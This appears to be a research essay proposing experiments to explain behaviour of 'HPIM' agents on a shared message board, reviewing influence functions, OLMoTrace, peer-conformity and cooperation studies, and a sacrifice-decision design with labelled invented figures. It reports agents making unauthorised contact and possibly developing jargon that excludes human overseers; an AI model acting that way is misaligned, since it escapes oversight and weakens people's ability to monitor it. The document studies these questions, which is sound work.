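A real model has billions of parameters, so nobody can compute H exactly. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used an approximation that worked for models with up to 52 billion parameters. It found that a training example's influence dropped almost to zero when its key phrases came in the opposite order. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that the method did poorly in most of the paper's tests. It attributed the poor results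 to the approximation, uncertainty about whether training had settled, and the fact that a change in a model's parameters need not change its behaviour much.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful check so far in *Under the Influence*. They trained one model on a body of text and another on the same text without any sentences that had a certain property, such as containing a reflexive like "himself". They then found the test cases that only the first model got right and checked whether influence functions picked out the sentences that made the difference. On average the high-scoring examples were relevant, but they did not always have the property. These were GPT-2-type models trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens, which is tiny by 2026 standards.

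For the July board, the method could pick out the wrong texts, because attribution from a single output can favour similar wording over similar meaning, as Kowal, Paulo and Jaburi (2026) warn in *Concept Influence*. The top results for "Sacrifice rational" might be other two-word verdicts rather than the training texts that led the model to give way to a group. Their alternative starts from a pattern inside the model that represents an abstract trait, and looks for the training data that strengthened it. On models that had become broadly malicious after narrow training, it did about as well as ordinary influence functions with less computation. It seems better suited to greater-good reasoning, because the trait matters more there than the exact phrase.

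Even a good influence score is only an estimate of how changing the training data would affect the model, and *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which such estimates corresponded only weakly to the actual effect. Anyone who used influence functions on HPIM would still want to retrain at least a small model to confirm that the data they most suspect has the estimated effect.

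### Text matching

OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, does something simpler. It searches the training data of the institute's OLMo models for passages that match an output word for word. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe the main steps:

1. The program finds the longest stretches of the output that appear verbatim in the training data.
2. It keeps the rarest, about one for every 20 tokens of output. It measures rarity by multiplying together the frequencies of the tokens, so long stretches of unusual words come first.
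3. It fetches up to ten passages for each stretch and ranks the documents by how well they fit the whole exchange.

The index lists every position in the training data in alphabetical order, so the program can look up a phrase the way a person looks up a word in a dictionary. It searches 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds.

A match proves that the model had a chance to learn the phrase, but not that it learned it from the matching documents. Liu and colleagues say that users should not read those documents as causes of the output. *STRIDE* (2026) gives a reason for this caution. It used 256 subsets of the training data to measure how much the data affected 500 test outputs. A common measure of word overlap correlated at less than 0.1 with those effects at all four model sizes, up to 1.38 billion parameters.

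The board's messages would also be hard to match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace did badly on passages longer than 15 tokens in code with renamed variables, because each new name interrupts the match. Nearly every message on the board contains agents' handles and task labels, which would also interrupt matches. A researcher would have to remove these and translate the rest into ordinary words before searching, so the search would use a translation rather than the original messages.

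Text matching needs the full training data, and influence functions also need the model's parameters. OpenAI gives its customers neither, so only OpenAI could run these tests on its models. An outsider could set up a message board for OLMo agents and trace what they wrote to OLMo's training data, but the result would be about OLMo, not OpenAI's models.

Even with HPIM switched off, OpenAI could search its transcripts from training, when agents used an earlier message board. If words like HOLD, VETO and "lane" already had their July uses there, the agents may have learned them in RL rather than developed them in July. If the words were missing or meant something else, the case for new conventions would be much stronger. This is probably the easiest informative test available, since it would take a text search and some reading.

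### Before and after collaboration training

OpenAI could test the RL explanation directly by comparing three saved versions of one model: one from before the RL, one after RL that included the collaboration tool, and one after the same amount of RL on tasks that agents did alone. Each version would get the same impossible but harmless tasks in a sealed environment, with an empty shared store where agents could leave notes. Researchers would count how many agents post notes, how many help a stranger to their own disadvantage, and how often they drop words like "to" and "the".

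The third version, with solo training, matters because RL changes many things at once. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of agents help a stranger before RL, 18% after solo training and 45% after collaboration training. RL in general would then account for 8 points of the increase and collaboration for another 27. Without the solo version, all 35 points would seem to come from the collaboration tool.

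OpenAI has not published an experiment like this. Its closest result is the rate of unauthorised contact over one training run, with no comparison run without the tool. Only OpenAI could do the full experiment on HPIM, and only if it kept the earlier versions and was willing to reactivate the model. METR could not query even the finished HPIM, so it could not check whether a fresh copy with an empty board would start leaving notes. Outside researchers could train an open model in the three ways described. This could show that collaboration training can produce such habits, but not that it did so in HPIM.

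### Alone and in groups

Another test is to run the same model under three conditions: alone, alone with a recorded message board where nobody replies, and in a live group. The recorded board separates the effect of reading messages from the effect of interacting. If an agent picks up the clipped style and the talk of sacrifice from old messages, interaction isn't needed to explain them. If new terms such as RESETWATCH appear only in live groups, reading alone doesn't account for them.

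In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) ran a similar experiment that included GPT-5.6 Sol. Chen put agents into small societies of two groups with arbitrary names and let them share out points for ten rounds. Each agent then faced single decisions that differed in only one respect. In the main version, an agent had ten points to keep or divide between a member of its own group and an outsider.

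Sol gave its own group 2.2 points more than the outsider because of the group name alone. Seeing the record of the ten rounds added 5.1 points. Chen also wrote false records. When these showed groups treating everyone equally, favouritism almost vanished, and when they showed an agent's own group favouring the other side, the agent favoured the other side too. This happened with all fifteen OpenAI models in the study. Chen concludes that the agents were conforming to behaviour they had observed.

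That is good evidence that a record of what peers have done can change what a model like Sol does, even to its own disadvantage. It makes "peers doing it" more believable as a real cause rather than an excuse. But the agents in the study divided points, and Chen did not measure vocabulary. Models also differ a great deal. GPT-6 Astra split its points evenly in 590 of 592 replies after live rounds, although it responded to a strongly partisan false record. So Sol's results may not hold for HPIM.

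*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) reports that agents began to volunteer help when they could see one another's messages, and that an instruction to send requests only through an administrator suppressed cooperation. Anyone with access to a capable model can run such experiments, as long as the tasks are harmless. METR had access to Sol and could in principle have compared Sol agents with and without a board, but it spent its limited time at OpenAI on the transcripts. It could not have made that comparison for HPIM.

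### Can a fresh instance read the messages?

Researchers could test METR's impression that agents understood messages at once by measuring how well readers understand a sample of them. For each message, they would write questions about who it is for, what its writer wants, and what the reader should do next, and take the answers from the writer's own transcript. They would then give the test to fresh instances of HPIM, Sol and other companies' models, and to some security engineers. Every reader would see some messages with no context, some with the writer's task description, and some with earlier messages from the board.

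With four possible answers to each question, a reader who guesses gets 25% right, so a fair score is

comprehension = (share correct − 0.25) ÷ 0.75

A reader who answered 70% of the questions correctly would score 0.6. If HPIM does better than other models given the same context, sharing a model helps. If the task description brings all readers to the same level, METR's guess about shared context is right, but the shared work matters rather than the shared model. A large gain from earlier messages would mean that the board had conventions a newcomer had to learn. If people given all the context still failed while every model succeeded, that would be the first real sign of a code that excludes people, though it could also mean that the engineers were tired of reading text in capitals. Testing a version of each message in plain sentences would help to rule out fatigue.

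BIND_FORGE would be a good item to include. If several fresh instances independently gave it the same meaning, and the agents who received it had acted on that meaning, it was working jargon. Agreement among instances would not be enough, since copies of one model can make the same wrong guess.

Nobody seems to have published such a test. METR came nearest when it had models sort messages by project, but it gave them context first and did not score their understanding. METR did not have HPIM, so it could not show a fresh copy of that model the founder's call for help and ask what the message meant. Outsiders can already run a small version of the test, because METR's report prints dozens of messages and Sol is publicly available. They should avoid models trained after the report's release on August 26, 2026, because their training data may include METR's explanations. Research on the naming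 game has the same data-leakage problem.

### Separating the agent's loss from the group's gain

The last experiment tests whether an agent that agrees to a sacrifice weighs what it would lose against what the group would gain. While working on a task, the agent receives a message asking it to end its run for an experiment that will help the other agents. The message always has the same wording, including the word "sacrifice", and only a neutral status report changes. The report gives the agent's chance of success as 10% or 80%, and the expected gain to the group as 0.3 or 5 extra passes. The experimenters should use pilot runs to find conditions that make these figures true, for instance by varying the time allowed for the same task.

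By the earlier calculation, an agent that values another agent's pass at a fraction w of its own will agree when w times the group's gain exceeds its own chance. Each of the four cases therefore has a threshold that w must exceed for an agent to agree.

| | Group gains 0.3 passes | Group gains 5 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own chance is 10% | w above 0.33 | w above 0.02 |
| Agent's own chance is 80% | w above 2.67 | w above 0.16 |

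An agent that tries to maximize the total has a w of 1, so it should refuse only when its own chance is high and the group's gain is small. The next table shows five patterns an experiment might find, with invented percentages.

| Pattern (invented results) | Own chance 10%, gain 0.3 | Own chance 10%, gain 5 | Own chance 80%, gain 0.3 | Own chance 80%, gain 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs both | 85% agree | 95% agree | 15% agree | 85% agree |
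| Protects its own chance | 90% agree | 92% agree | 15% agree | 18% agree |
| Follows the group's gain | 12% agree | 88% agree | 10% agree | 85% agree |
| Always agrees | 90% agree | 91% agree | 89% agree | 90% agree |
| Agrees more when it costs more | 55% agree | 57% agree | 85% agree | 88% agree |

An agent that weighs both is doing what "Rational expected aggregate: sacrifice" claims. This would be the best evidence that greater-good reasoning guides action.

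An agent that protects its own chance gives up a run only when the run is nearly worthless, however much the others would gain. No fixed value of w produces this pattern. The agent's talk of helping hundreds would then have no effect on its decision, except perhaps to break a tie.

Answers that follow the group's gain are harder to interpret. The agent may be ignoring its own loss, or it may value others' passes at about a quarter of its own, and either would produce the same four answers. Adding a case with an even larger loss for the agent or a smaller gain for the group could distinguish the two.

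If an agent agrees whatever the stakes, the reasons it gives are probably after-the-fact justifications. Rewording the request without "sacrifice" would then show how much the wording contributes. If agreement rises with the stakes, that would point to the script reading, in which the agent is continuing a familiar story.

The July cases can't settle this. KAM1196A and EARLY[big] both believed they had little to lose and the group had much to gain. Under each of the first four patterns, about nine in ten agents would agree in that situation. Agent 49903's refusal is evidence against a general habit of agreeing, but it is only one agent, and nobody was pressing it to go ahead.

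The experiment needs a fair number of runs. In the first pattern, the larger gain adds 10 points to the agreement rate when the agent has little to lose and 70 when it has a lot. The difference between these two effects identifies weighing, and with 100 runs in each case, its margin of error could be up to 20 points either way. Each run also needs its own board, or the agents will copy one another's answers.

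The closest published test is in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026). Six players start with 40 units each and can pay into a shared pool over ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120, a disaster may wipe out everyone's savings. The researchers changed the probability of the disaster while keeping the wording fixed, and in other games changed the wording. They ran 3,950 games with five models.

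Four of the five models paid about an equal share at every risk above zero. Four of the five also paid when the risk was zero, even though paying protected nobody and lost the player money. Neutral wording made little difference, but when an added sentence in the prompt said that only the player's own payoff mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5's average payment at zero risk fell from 18 units to 0.3. Several models also correctly identified which choice had the better payoff at a given risk, then kept paying the same amount.

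These results look most like what we would expect from the agent that always agrees. They suggest that such models can cooperate by default, and that this default can depend more on how the prompt states the goal than on the size of the stakes. The two-by-two should therefore use the same words for the agent's goal throughout, and a correct answer about the odds shouldn't count as proof that the agent used them. Huynh and colleagues changed the risk for all six players at once, so their game can't separate an agent's own loss from the group's gain. They also recorded choices but not reasoning, and had only ten games for each condition.

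Any group with access to capable agents could run the two-by-two, and Sol would be an obvious choice. The most direct version for HPIM would restart EARLY[big] from its transcript, just before the others told it to go ahead, and change one line at a time: its remaining budget, the number of agents who would benefit, or the order itself. METR had the transcripts but not the model, so it could not test how EARLY[big] would have decided under other conditions.
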